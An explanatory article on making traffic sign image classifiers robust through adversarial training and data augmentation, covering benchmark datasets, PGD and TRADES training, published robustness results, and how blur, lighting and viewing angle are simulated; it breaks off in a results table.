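# Adversarial training combined with data augmentation for traffic sign classifiers

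## Traffic sign classifiers, their test sets and the two ways they fail

Adversarial training and data augmentation both aim to make an image classifier more reliable by changing its training images. Data augmentation adds altered copies that keep the correct label, such as a stop sign that is blurred, dimly lit or skewed as if seen from the side of the road. Adversarial training uses adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered so that the classifier misreads them but a person would not. The training program generates new adversarial examples against the current model as it learns. Both methods suit traffic signs because signs stand outdoors in all weather and anyone can tamper with them.

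### What a sign classifier does

A traffic sign classifier takes a small picture that contains a sign and little else, and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers commonly shrink each picture to 32 by 32 pixels, so the input is 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at each pixel. A neural network turns these numbers into a score for each class, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score.

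A network trained to recognize 43 German signs returns one of those 43 labels for any picture, even one that doesn't show a sign. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) exploited this in *DARTS*. They made 20 altered versions of each of seven company logos, with each version aimed at a randomly chosen traffic sign, and the classifier returned the intended sign for 85.71% of them.

A separate program, the detector, finds the sign in the scene. The one that Sitawarin and colleagues used smooths a video frame, extracts the edges and searches them for circles. Their software then crops the patch around each circle, resizes it for the classifier, and discards the classifier's answer if the top score falls below a threshold. Detectors need their own test data, such as *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* from the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which consists of 900 whole road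 scenes with zero to six signs in each. A classifier's accuracy figure therefore holds only if the detector has found the sign and framed it properly, and an attack that works on a cropped picture may work less well in a complete system.

### Three datasets

Most research on sign classifiers uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which began as a contest in 2011. As Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe in *Man vs. Computer* (2012), they recorded about ten hours of daytime video from a car on German roads and cut out the signs. They call the run of frames that shows one physical sign a track. They dropped tracks with fewer than 30 images and classes with fewer than nine tracks, then kept 30 evenly spaced images from each remaining track. That left 51,840 images of more than 1,700 signs in 43 classes.

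GTSRB has a fair amount of natural variation within each track, but no night images. Distant signs appear at low resolution, near ones tend to be blurred by the car's motion, and the light and perspective change as the car passes. Even so, classifiers have little room left to improve their ordinary accuracy on GTSRB. On the Institut für Neuroinformatik leaderboard, human subjects score 98.84% and the best network scores 99.71%, which is about 37 errors in 12,630 test images.

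Almost everyone tests on those same 12,630 images, but the number of training images differs between papers because the contest released its data in stages. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011), in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, divided the data into three sets, keeping all images of one physical sign in the same set. About half the data was for training, a quarter for testing in an online round in January 2011, and the last quarter for testing in the final that August. In July, the Institut für Neuroinformatik announced on its news page for the contest that it had merged the two sets already published into the official training set for all later work. It has 39,209 images, the figure that Sitawarin and colleagues give.

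The figure of 34,799 refers to the same data with the validation images held back. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lists 34,799 training images and 4,410 validation images, which add up to 39,209. *Traffic Sign Classifier* on Intel DevMesh, a student project for an online course on self-driving cars, uses the same split, so the split may have passed into research from teaching material.

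A copy of GTSRB on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, has only 26,640 training images. That is 12,569 fewer than the official 39,209, a difference close to the roughly 12,500 images of the online test, so this copy almost certainly has only the first-stage training data. The same may be true of the loader in torchvision, a widely used programming library. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.gtsrb* fetches the training images from an archive without "final" in its name, while the matching test archive does have the word. This is the first thing to check when comparing two published accuracies, because a network trained on 26,640 images has had about a third less data than one trained on the official set, regardless of method.

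The LISA dataset has more than 7,000 annotated signs of 47 types from the United States, seen by day and by night and sometimes blurred. A few types account for most of the signs, and researchers usually drop the rare ones. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, use a common version with 16 classes and 6,834 images, a fifth of them for testing. They trained eight different networks on it, which scored between 99.27% and 99.85%. The test set has fewer than 1,400 images, so the best and worst networks differ by about eight images. On GTSRB, the same eight designs scored between 96.06% and 99.43%.

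CURE-TSR controls the conditions in which a sign appears, which GTSRB and LISA do not. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology released it in 2017 with 14 classes of sign and 12 challenging conditions, including rain, snow, haze, shadow, darkness, blur and a dirty lens. Each condition comes at five severities, from mild at 1 to extreme at 5, so one can measure how a classifier's accuracy changes as the image gets worse. The researchers added the conditions with image-editing software, which gave them this control but made the images somewhat less realistic. The Hugging Face copy of GTSRB offers something similar on a smaller scale, with seven altered versions of the test set that include motion blur, noise and changed contrast.

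### Natural variation and attack

A traffic sign classifier can fail under natural conditions such as snow, fog, a low sun or an odd angle of approach. The sensible measure of this damage is an average over the conditions a car is likely to meet. A classifier can also fail because an attacker has searched for a condition that makes it fail. The relevant measure is then the worst case the attacker can produce, rather than the average.

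The same classifier can do well by one measure and badly by the other. Suppose it misreads a sign only when light hits the sign from one direction in a hundred. Cars passing at random hours will encounter the error about 1% of the time, but an attacker with a lamp can cause it every time.

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still labels correctly under a stated attack. Let *f(x)* be the classifier's answer for an image *x*, *y* the correct label, and *S* the set of changes the attacker can make. An image counts towards clean accuracy if *f(x) = y*. Under the ideal definition, it counts towards robust accuracy only if *f(x + δ) = y* for every change *δ* in *S*.

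Researchers cannot try every *δ*, so they search for a harmful one and count the image as safe if they find none. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the ideal figure, and a weak search makes a classifier look more robust than it is. A robust accuracy figure also means little unless the size of *S* is given. For attacks that may alter the whole image, this size is usually given as a pixel budget, the most that any pixel value may change on the scale from 0 to 255.

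Chen and colleagues measured both clean and robust accuracy on GTSRB. Their network with ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 98.57%. Its accuracy fell to 21.05% under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps towards a wrong answer, with a pixel budget of 8/255. A network of the same design with adversarial training scored 97.59% clean and 83.24% under the same attack. Adversarial training therefore raised robust accuracy by 62 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Chen and colleagues also used data augmentation for both networks, rotating, shifting and skewing the training images until each class had 10,000 of them. Their comparison therefore isolates the effect of adversarial training when augmentation is already present, but doesn't show what the augmentation contributed.

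Researchers who attack physical signs often report a success rate instead of robust accuracy. This is the share of pictures that the classifier gives the specific wrong label the attacker chose. Subtracting it from 100% does not give robust accuracy, because an attack counts as failed if the classifier mistakes a stop sign for a sign other than the one the attacker chose. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that accuracy can be zero even when the success rate is zero.

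### What an attacker can change

Published attacks differ mainly in what the attacker can alter. Some make small changes to every pixel, within a set limit, which requires access to the digital image. On a real sign, the changes might be too faint for a camera to register. Patch attacks change the pixels in a small region by any amount, and the physical version is a sticker on a sign. Other attacks change the light on the sign rather than its surface, by casting a shadow of a chosen shape or projecting a pattern.

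In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds altered images to the training data before the classifier is trained, such as stop signs with a small coloured square and a false label. The trained classifier then misclassifies signs whenever the square appears.

### The stop sign with stickers

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) brought this problem to wide attention in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign, arranged to pass for graffiti. Their classifier, a small network trained on the 17 most common LISA classes, had a clean accuracy of 91%. They photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, and the classifier returned "Speed Limit 45" for all 15 pictures. They also filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour and tested every tenth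 frame, and the classifier gave the same wrong answer in 84.8% of them. Without the stickers, it recognised the stop sign every time.

A second network, trained on GTSRB with American stop signs in place of the German ones, did little better. In pictures taken from the same 15 positions, it classified the sign as "Speed Limit 80" in 12 and "Keep Right" in another. In the drive-by test, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of frames.

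These numbers should be read with caution because Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the networks they attacked and cropped every picture by hand. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the share of pictures with the intended wrong label fell to 70% for the LISA network and 60% for the GTSRB one. The share with any wrong label was still 90% and 100%, respectively, and missing a stop sign is dangerous whichever sign the car reads instead. Sitawarin and colleagues used an automatic detector to crop the pictures in drive-by tests of their own altered signs, and still report success rates above 90%.

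The choice of network matters more. Pavlitska and colleagues computed similar attacks, printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The small LISA network from the sticker study returned the attacker's label in 100% of frames. A network that first straightens the picture with a learned geometric correction never did so when trained on LISA. When the same design was trained on GTSRB, an inconspicuous version of the attack never worked, but a more visible version worked in every frame. So the sticker study probably used an unusually fragile network, but sturdier designs are not reliably safe either.

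The study matters for training classifiers because the stickers kept working as the distance, angle and light changed. Eykholt and colleagues concluded that defenders should not rely on ordinary variation in road conditions to spoil a carefully computed attack. A classifier on the road may face an attack and poor viewing conditions in the same frame, so it would be natural to train it for both.

It is hard to predict whether training for both kinds of failure protects a classifier against both, and how much accuracy it loses on ordinary signs. Varied images might teach a network to rely on a sign's outline and symbol, which a small attack cannot easily disturb. But a small network that must fit blurred signs, tilted signs and adversarial examples all at once may fit each of them less well. To settle this, one could train a GTSRB classifier four times, with data augmentation, with adversarial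 training, with both and with neither, and test all four versions in bad conditions and under attack. No one appears to have published that experiment, so the evidence comes from studies that each make part of the comparison, some of them on other kinds of image.

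## How adversarial training works on sign images

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the internal numbers that turn pixel values into scores, until the network classifies its training images well. The training program measures progress with a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network gives "stop" a probability of 90% for a stop sign, the loss is 0.11, and if it gives only 10%, the loss is 2.30. In adversarial training, the program changes the images to raise the loss before each adjustment of the weights. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

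### The objective

Aleksander Madry and colleagues wrote this aim in 2017 as a minimum over a maximum, and Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, applied it to traffic signs:

*min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε*

As before, *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and *δ* the attacker's change, which the condition *‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε* keeps within the pixel budget *ε*. *f(x + δ; θ)* is the set of probabilities that a network with weights *θ* gives for the altered image, and *L* is the loss. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change can cause on that image. *E* averages these highest losses over the training data, and the outer minimization finds the weights that make this average as small as possible.

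The label *y* stays fixed, which makes sense only if a person could still read the sign after the worst permitted change. The budget applies to each colour value separately, so an attack with a budget of 8 can change all 3,072 values in a small sign image by 8.

Some papers use *ε* for a different limit. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which includes networks trained on 32 by 32 GTSRB images, *ε* is the number of pixels the attack may change, which is 72 out of 1,024 in training and 12 in testing. Results under these limits can't be compared with results for a whole-image budget of 8/255.

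### One training step

No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so the training program searches for it, usually with PGD. The program first draws a batch of training images, often 128, then adds a random amount between −*ε* and +*ε* to each colour value so that the search doesn't always start from the same place.

The program then runs the altered image through the network and computes the loss. Working backwards through the layers, it finds the gradient, which shows for each of the 3,072 inputs whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The weights stay fixed during this search. PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient value and moves every input by the same step size *α* in the direction that raises the loss. Finally, it clips the result, which means that any value outside the budget goes back to the nearest permitted value. In symbols, one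 step is

*x(t + 1) = Proj( x(t) + α · sign(∇L) )*

where *∇L* is the gradient and *Proj* is the clipping.

If a pixel's red value is 120, the budget is 8 and the step is 2, the permitted range is 112 to 128. If the search starts at 120 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, so the program clips it back to 128. From a random start at 117, it would pass through 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, then stop at 128. If the gradient turned negative, the value would move back down by 2. A value that began at 252 would stop at 255, the brightest a pixel can be.

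After the last step, the program updates the weights as usual, but using the altered images with their correct labels. It then discards those images. When the same sign comes up again, the weights have changed and the old alteration may no longer be the worst one, so the program computes a new one.

The number and size of the steps have to suit the budget. Wu and colleagues trained with seven steps, each a quarter of the budget, so four steps are enough to move a pixel from its original value to the limit. *Ignition Phase* (2025), a study of ways to speed up adversarial training, uses 20 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255 and a random start, so the pixel example worked by hand matches current practice.

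In *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification using the LISA Dataset*, Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025) attacked an ordinary 47-class network with ten steps of 0.02, so the attack could change a pixel value by at most 0.20. That is probably why raising the budget from 0.20 to 0.30 left accuracy at 4.21%.

Early work on signs did not recompute the altered images during training. *Building Robust Deep Neural Networks for Road Sign Detection* (Aung, Fadila and colleagues, 2017) generated altered GTSRB images once, against a separate small network, and added them to the training data of a deeper one. It also used defensive distillation, which retrains a network on softened versions of its own outputs. Accuracy on altered test images rose from 50.89% to 91.46%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 98.77% to 98.30%.

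The apparently large gain was measured on altered images from the same small network that produced the altered training images. Aung and colleagues never attacked the finished classifier directly, so 91.46% is little evidence of how it would perform against someone who could. The figures also combine the effects of the altered images and distillation.

### Single-step training and the cost of the search

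Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Training with seven steps therefore takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with 20 steps takes about 21 times as much.

The alternative that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of the full budget, giving *x + ε · sign(∇L)*. In the example above, the red value would jump from 120 to 128 or 112. Training then takes about twice as much computation as usual. But the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting image, so one long step can miss an image with higher loss that several short steps would find.

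Testing an ordinary sign classifier only with FGSM, a single-step attack, can make it look much safer than it is under PGD, which takes many steps. Tadessa and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 84.93%, which fell to 17.26% under FGSM and 5.19% under PGD at a budget of 0.10. The gap is wider in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), which tests three networks on GTSRB with a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255. FGSM lowered their accuracy only modestly, but PGD cut the accuracy of AlexNet, an older network design, by 47.38%.

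The same weakness can ruin training. A network may learn to withstand FGSM's single large step while remaining vulnerable to other changes within the budget, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes it as a sudden drop in robust accuracy on test images to near zero after some point in training. Clean accuracy can stay high while this happens, as the experiments in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) show. Anyone who trains a sign classifier with FGSM should therefore test it regularly with a multi-step attack and keep a copy from before any collapse.

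Single-step training can work reasonably well when the collapse does not occur. *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size* compares training methods for a ResNet18 network on images other than traffic signs. Ten-step PGD training took 103 minutes and gave 80.22% accuracy on clean images and 48.55% under a 50-step attack. FGSM with a random start gave 82.33% on clean images but only about 45% under the same attack.

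Another way to save time is to attack only some of the images. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) run PGD on 20–30% of each batch and leave the rest unaltered. They choose the images for which a harmless alteration, such as a shifted crop, changes the network's scores most relative to the change in the image. Attacking a quarter of the images with ten steps would cut the average work from 11 passes per image to about 3.5, plus the computation needed to choose them. On four standard image collections, none of which contains traffic signs, robust accuracy was comparable to or higher than that of other adversarial training methods.

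Adversarial training takes less computation for signs than for large photographs because the images and networks are small. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) needed 1.25 hours on average to train a classifier adversarially on one graphics card, using 22,050 synthetic images of seven signs.

### Weighing clean against robust behaviour

The min-max objective contains only altered images, so nothing in it directly rewards correct answers on ordinary ones. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists lower clean accuracy as a shortcoming of basic adversarial training, along with robust accuracy that is still modest. It describes TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, as a milestone in improving on this. TRADES replaces the single loss with two terms:

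*L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )*

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second contains *KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. PGD searches for the *δ* that makes this divergence largest. The weight *1/λ* sets how much the divergence counts, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses the usually recommended value of 6.

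Suppose a two-class network gives an unaltered stop sign probabilities of 90% for "stop" and 10% for "yield". After the worst change that PGD can find, these become 60% and 40%. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so with a weight of 6 the total is about 1.46. Nearly all of this total comes from the change in the probabilities. Standard adversarial training would use only the 60% and give a loss of 0.51.

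The second term ignores the correct label. If the network gives the same wrong answer before and after the attack, the divergence is zero and only the first term pushes it towards the right one. Reducing the weight on the second term therefore favours correct answers on ordinary images over steady answers under attack, so a sign classifier that loses too much clean accuracy can be retrained with a smaller weight and the same pixel budget. In the ResNet18 comparison, TRADES and ordinary PGD training differed little at their usual settings. TRADES took 111 minutes and scored 80.71% on clean images and 48.98% under the 50-step attack, with both scores within half a point of those for PGD training.

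### Raising the budget in stages

A large budget can keep the network from learning anything useful, because the altered images are too hard for a network that cannot yet classify ordinary signs. Wu and colleagues found that standard adversarial training made no progress at a budget of 16, so they used curriculum training, which Cai and colleagues had proposed in 2018. They first trained with a budget of 4, then doubled it to 8, 16 and 32, continuing each time from the weights they already had.

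Their sign data came from LISA. They kept the 16 classes with the best images, leaving 3,509 training images and 1,148 validation images at 32 by 32 pixels. They used the small network from the sticker study. It has three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and a final layer that combines them. The table gives accuracy on the validation images under a 20-step PGD attack. All budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale.

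| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Attack budget 2 | Attack budget 4 | Attack budget 8 | Attack budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 98.69% | 89.54% | 61.58% | 24.65% | 5.14% |
| 4 | 99.13% | 96.95% | 91.90% | 56.53% | 12.02% |
| 8 | 98.72% | 96.68% | 93.64% | 76.22% | 28.13% |
| 16 | 96.95% | 95.03% | 92.51% | 86.76% | 54.01% |
| 32 | 65.63% | 53.83% | 50.78% | 46.08% | 36.49% |

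Adversarial training with budgets up to 8 did not measurably reduce clean accuracy. The model trained at a budget of 4 scored slightly higher than the ordinary model, but the difference is about five images, well within sampling error. Under an attack with a budget of 8, the ordinary model's accuracy was 24.65%, compared with 76.22% for the model trained at that budget.

Training at an attack budget of 16 gave better protection against attacks of 8 than training at 8 did (86.76% compared with 76.22%), and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. It may therefore help to train for larger attacks than those expected. Against weaker attacks, with a budget of 4, the model trained at 8 was about one point ahead.

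Training at 32 reduced clean accuracy to 65.63%, and the model did worse under an attack of 8 than the one trained at 4. A perturbation of 32 lets each colour value move up or down by 32, a band covering a quarter of the full range, which may be enough to erase the symbol on a dim or faded sign. On Wu and colleagues' separate test set of 40 stop signs, the networks trained at 32 misread more than 90% of the unaltered signs. A model can thus have an overall accuracy of 65.63% and still misread nearly all signs in the class that matters most for safety.

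These robust accuracies are probably too high. Under an attack of 16, the model trained at 16 scored 64.02% when Wu and colleagues used seven attack steps and 54.01% when they used 20, so the extra steps were still finding new failures. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, as the standard benchmark. For one network trained on small photographs of objects and animals, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Results from the small LISA network may also not apply to other designs, since Pavlitska and colleagues later found it unusually easy to fool with printed signs.

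### Faces lose accuracy sooner

Wu and colleagues ran the same curriculum on photographs of ten people, using a larger network and images of 224 by 224 pixels. Clean accuracy was 98.94% with ordinary training and fell to 97.45%, 96.17%, 90.64% and 80.85% at budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32. At a budget of 16, the face classifier had lost more than eight points and the sign classifier less than two. At 32, the sign classifier had lost more, with a drop of 33 points compared with 18 for the face classifier.

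As on signs, robust accuracy on faces rose and then fell as the training budget increased. Under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8, the ordinary model got every face wrong, the model trained with a budget of 16 did best at 73.62%, and the one trained with a budget of 32 scored 63.82%.

The staged budgets also made a bigger difference for faces. At a training budget of 8, with one person left out of the test, clean accuracy was 96.84% with staged training and 66.54% with training directly at 8. For signs, with one class left out, the figures were 98.96% and 95.62%. Some of this gain may come from the extra training in the stages. The two experiments also differ in network, image size and number of classes, so they do not prove that signs are easier to defend because of how they look. They do show that a loss of accuracy measured on faces or general photographs cannot be assumed to apply to signs.

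### Newer evidence on German signs

Chen and colleagues, also in 2019, found a large gain in robust accuracy on GTSRB and a loss of about one point in clean accuracy, which agrees well with the LISA table. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the staged-budget experiment on GTSRB or reported both clean and robust accuracy for PGD training at 8/255 on all 43 classes.

Recent studies come close without filling this gap. The 2025 study of three GTSRB networks tested PGD attacks on networks with ordinary training. Ibrahum, Shang and Hong, in *How Resilient Are Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Classification Tasks?*, used FGSM and PGD in training on the full GTSRB data, and on Belgian and Chinese signs. They report that this made their networks more robust, but they tested budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these correspond to about 3, 26 and 255 on the 0–255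 scale, and the last would let an attacker replace the whole image. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests GTSRB and LISA classifiers against physical attacks that use stickers, light and shadows.

Shua and colleagues later tested adversarial training on synthetic signs, using AutoAttack. They placed the symbols of seven GTSRB classes into photographs of Austrian road signs, then applied up to eight random alterations to each image, such as noise, motion blur and darkening. A ResNet-18 trained with SCORE, one of the strongest published training methods at the time, reached a clean accuracy of 87.84% and a robust accuracy of 49.25% at a pixel budget of 8/255. The robust accuracy is far below the 76% to 87% in the LISA experiment.

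The stronger attack probably explains part of the difference. The task was also harder, because the test images were themselves altered and showed road scenes absent from training. The seven signs also shared only two outlines, a red circle and a red triangle, so the network had to tell most of them apart by the small symbol inside.

Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy more here. In a separate comparison, Shua and colleagues measured 93.31% accuracy on the synthetic signs after ordinary training and 86.49% after adversarial training. They then tested both networks on real GTSRB photographs of the same seven classes. Neither network had been trained on these photographs. The ordinarily trained network scored 79.49% and the adversarially trained one 73.47%, so adversarial training lowered accuracy by six to seven points on both kinds of image.

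## How blur, lighting and viewing angle are simulated

PGD makes a small, separate change to each colour value. Simulating a driving condition involves adjusting only a few numbers, such as an angle or a blur width, but can change every pixel a great deal. For example, brightening a sign by 30 on the 0 to 255 scale is almost four times the change that a pixel limit of 8 allows, but a driver can still read the sign. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) similarly shows that moving a handwritten digit by up to three pixels produces large pixel differences, although a person sees the same digit.

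Below, *T(x; s)* stands for the image *x* after a transformation with setting *s*. Researchers have published ranges of *s* for rotation, shift and scale. Blur, lighting and resolution have no agreed standard, so the ranges given here are only reasonable starting points for a 32 by 32 pixel sign image. Looking at the altered images before training on them is worthwhile because an extreme setting can erase the symbol and make the label false.

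### Blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The grid of weights is called a kernel, and its weights add up to 1 so that the image keeps its overall brightness:

*x′(u, v) = Σ K(i, j) · x(u + i, v + j)*

In Gaussian blur, the weights follow a bell curve, falling with distance in proportion to *exp(−(i² + j²) / 2σ²)*. A sensible width *σ* for a small sign is 0.5 to 1.5 pixels. Motion blur gives equal weights to the pixels along a short line. With a horizontal line of five pixels, each weight is 0.2, so a black vertical stroke one pixel wide on a white background becomes a pale grey band five pixels wide, with a value of 204.

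A rough calculation gives the length of the motion-blur line. A car at 20 metres per second moves 20 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. If a sign 60 centimetres wide stands 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, its image moves by about a tenth of its own width in that time, or roughly three pixels in a 32-pixel crop. Lines of three to seven pixels therefore cover ordinary driving and some dimmer scenes with longer exposures.

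The formula blurs pixel values after the camera has processed them, whereas real blur happens in the light before the sensor records it. A headlamp reflected in a sign may be many times brighter than the sensor can record, so its real smear stays white, but the formula starts from a value capped at 255 and produces a dull grey streak. The sign also grows in the picture as the car approaches, so one side smears more than the other, while a single kernel smears every part equally. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point into something closer to a disc than a Gaussian bell curve.

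### Brightness, contrast and gamma

Three formulas cover most simulated lighting, and after each one the program clips the result to the range from 0 to 255:

- Brightness: *x′ = x + b*, with *b* between about −60 and 60.
- Contrast: *x′ = m + c · (x − m)*, where *m* is the image's mean value and *c* lies between about 0.5 and 1.5.
- Gamma: *x′ = 255 · (x / 255)^γ*, with *γ* between about 0.5 and 2.

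Changing the brightness shifts every pixel value by the same amount. Changing the contrast moves values towards or away from the mean, so with a mean of 128 and *c* = 0.5, values of 64 and 192 become 96 and 160. Gamma correction leaves black and white unchanged and shifts the tones between them. A value of 64 falls to 16 at *γ* = 2 and rises to 128 at *γ* = 0.5.

All three lighting adjustments apply one rule to the whole picture, but real light is uneven. A tree can cast a sharp-edged shadow across half the sign, a street lamp can tint it orange, and its reflective coating can return a car's headlamps as glare. In dim light, a camera also lengthens the exposure or amplifies the signal, which adds motion blur or noise. A daylight photograph darkened mathematically stays sharp and clean, so adding noise and motion blur makes it more like a real low-light photograph. Nothing can restore detail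 in an overexposed area, because every pixel there already has the value 255 and darkening only turns the area a flat grey.

### Viewing angle and distance

Rotation and shift move pixels instead of changing their values. With the centre of the image at (0, 0), a rotation by the angle *θ* followed by a shift of *(a, b)* sends the pixel at *(u, v)* to

*u′ = u · cos θ − v · sin θ + a*
*v′ = u · sin θ + v · cos θ + b*

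*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) allows rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image width, or three pixels in a 32-pixel image. Barbany Mayor adds shears of up to 20 degrees and scaling by a factor of 0.6 to 1.4. Thirty degrees is a large rotation for a traffic sign, which normally stands upright, although some signs get knocked askew.

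When an image is rotated by 30 degrees, a pixel 16 places to the right of the centre moves to a point 13.9 places right of the centre and 8 below it. That point falls between pixels, so the program interpolates between the neighbouring ones, which softens the image slightly. The rotation also leaves empty corners. Engstrom and colleagues filled them with black, and found that accuracy dropped significantly when they trained with black corners and tested with mirrored edges, or the reverse. A network can evidently learn a simulation's artefacts as well as the condition being simulated. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) reports that networks are similarly sensitive to the interpolation formula, and that training with random rotations reduced this sensitivity.

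An oblique view needs perspective, in which the far side of the sign looks smaller than the near side. The tool for this is a homography, a 3 by 3 matrix *H* that acts on the pixel's position with a 1 appended:

*(p, q, w) = H · (u, v, 1), then u′ = p / w and v′ = q / w*

For rotation, shift, shear and scaling, the bottom row of *H* is (0, 0, 1), so the divisor *w* is always 1 and parallel lines stay parallel. Changing the first two numbers in that row adds perspective. If the row is (0.01, 0, 1) and the rest of the matrix changes nothing, *w* is 1.16 at the right edge of a 32-pixel image and 0.84 at the left, so the right edge becomes 14% shorter and the left edge 19% taller. Few people set these numbers directly, because it is easier to move each corner of the image by a random amount, perhaps up to 15% of the width, and solve for the eight free numbers in *H* using the eight equations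 that the four corners supply.

A homography is the most faithful of these simulations because it is exact for a flat sign seen through an ideal lens. Its main fault is that it warps the background along with the sign, as if both lay in the same plane. It also omits lens distortion and the change in reflections when a sign is seen from the side.

The program simulates distance by averaging each block of 2 by 2 or 4 by 4 pixels and enlarging the result to the original size. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows a 60-centimetre sign 60 pixels wide at 10 metres and 12 pixels wide at 50 metres, so reducing the sign to 16 or 8 pixels corresponds to a distance of about 38 or 75 metres. However, averaging four pixels halves their random noise, so the simulated sign has less noise than a real distant one. The simulation also omits haze and video compression.

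### Choosing the setting

Each transformation leaves open which setting to use for which image. The search has the same form as the inner maximum of adversarial training, with a setting in place of the pixel changes:

*max over s of L(f(T(x; s)), y)*

Ordinary data augmentation draws one random setting of blur, lighting and viewing angle each time an image comes up, rather than searching for the setting that maximizes the classifier's loss. This adds almost no computation to training.

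Worst-of-k draws *k* random settings, runs all *k* versions of the image through the network and trains on the one with the highest loss. Ten draws require ten forward passes and one backward pass, instead of one of each. Engstrom and colleagues put the training time at roughly six times the usual. The chance of finding a harmful setting depends on how common such settings are. If a tenth of all settings make the network misclassify a given image, one draw has a 10% chance of hitting one of them and ten draws have a 65% chance. If only one setting in a hundred is harmful, ten draws have less than a 10% chance.

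The third option is gradient search, which applies PGD to the transformation's setting, such as the viewing angle, instead of to the pixels. It requires a transformation with a usable gradient and access to the network's internals, whereas worst-of-k requires only the network's outputs.

### Why gradient search gets stuck

Gradient search is good at finding pixel changes that fool a classifier, but bad at finding rotations and shifts that do. Engstrom and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy was 92.62% on unaltered images and 60.93% after one random rotation and shift per image. Gradient search with 200 steps per image reduced accuracy only to 62.69%, slightly less than the single random change did. Trying ten random rotations and shifts per image reduced it to 20.13%, and trying a full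 grid of 775 combinations of angle and shift reduced it to 2.80%.

A gradient search can miss the worst rotation because the loss rises and falls many times as an image turns. Suppose the loss has a low peak at 4 degrees and a high one at 17 degrees. A search that starts at 2 degrees climbs to 4 and stops, because every small step from there lowers the loss. Random draws can land near 17 degrees by chance. A pixel attack can change thousands of values, so it usually finds a way to keep raising the loss, and the peaks it reaches tend to be about equally high. Rotation and shift together have only three parameters, so a search has few ways around a low peak. On handwritten digits, Engstrom and colleagues found fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction.

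In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang plotted the loss on one photograph as they varied perspective, impulse noise, gamma contrast and simulated clouds. The loss jumped up and down with each of them, as it does with rotation. Fog and clouds probably pose an added difficulty because software commonly builds them from random textures, so a slightly different setting can put a dense patch over another part of the picture.

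A search without gradients can be more efficient than random sampling. Barbany Mayor stores the worst setting found so far for each training image and tries new ones close to it. If a new setting does more harm, it replaces the stored one and the search widens. Otherwise, the search narrows. The next pass through the data starts from the stored setting, so the search builds on earlier passes even though it tries few settings in each one.

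### Random draws against worst-case training

Researchers disagree about whether worst-of-k is worth the extra computation. Engstrom and colleagues found that it is. The table gives their results for CIFAR10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every point of the grid.

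| Data and training | Clean accuracy | One random rotation and shift | Worst case on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
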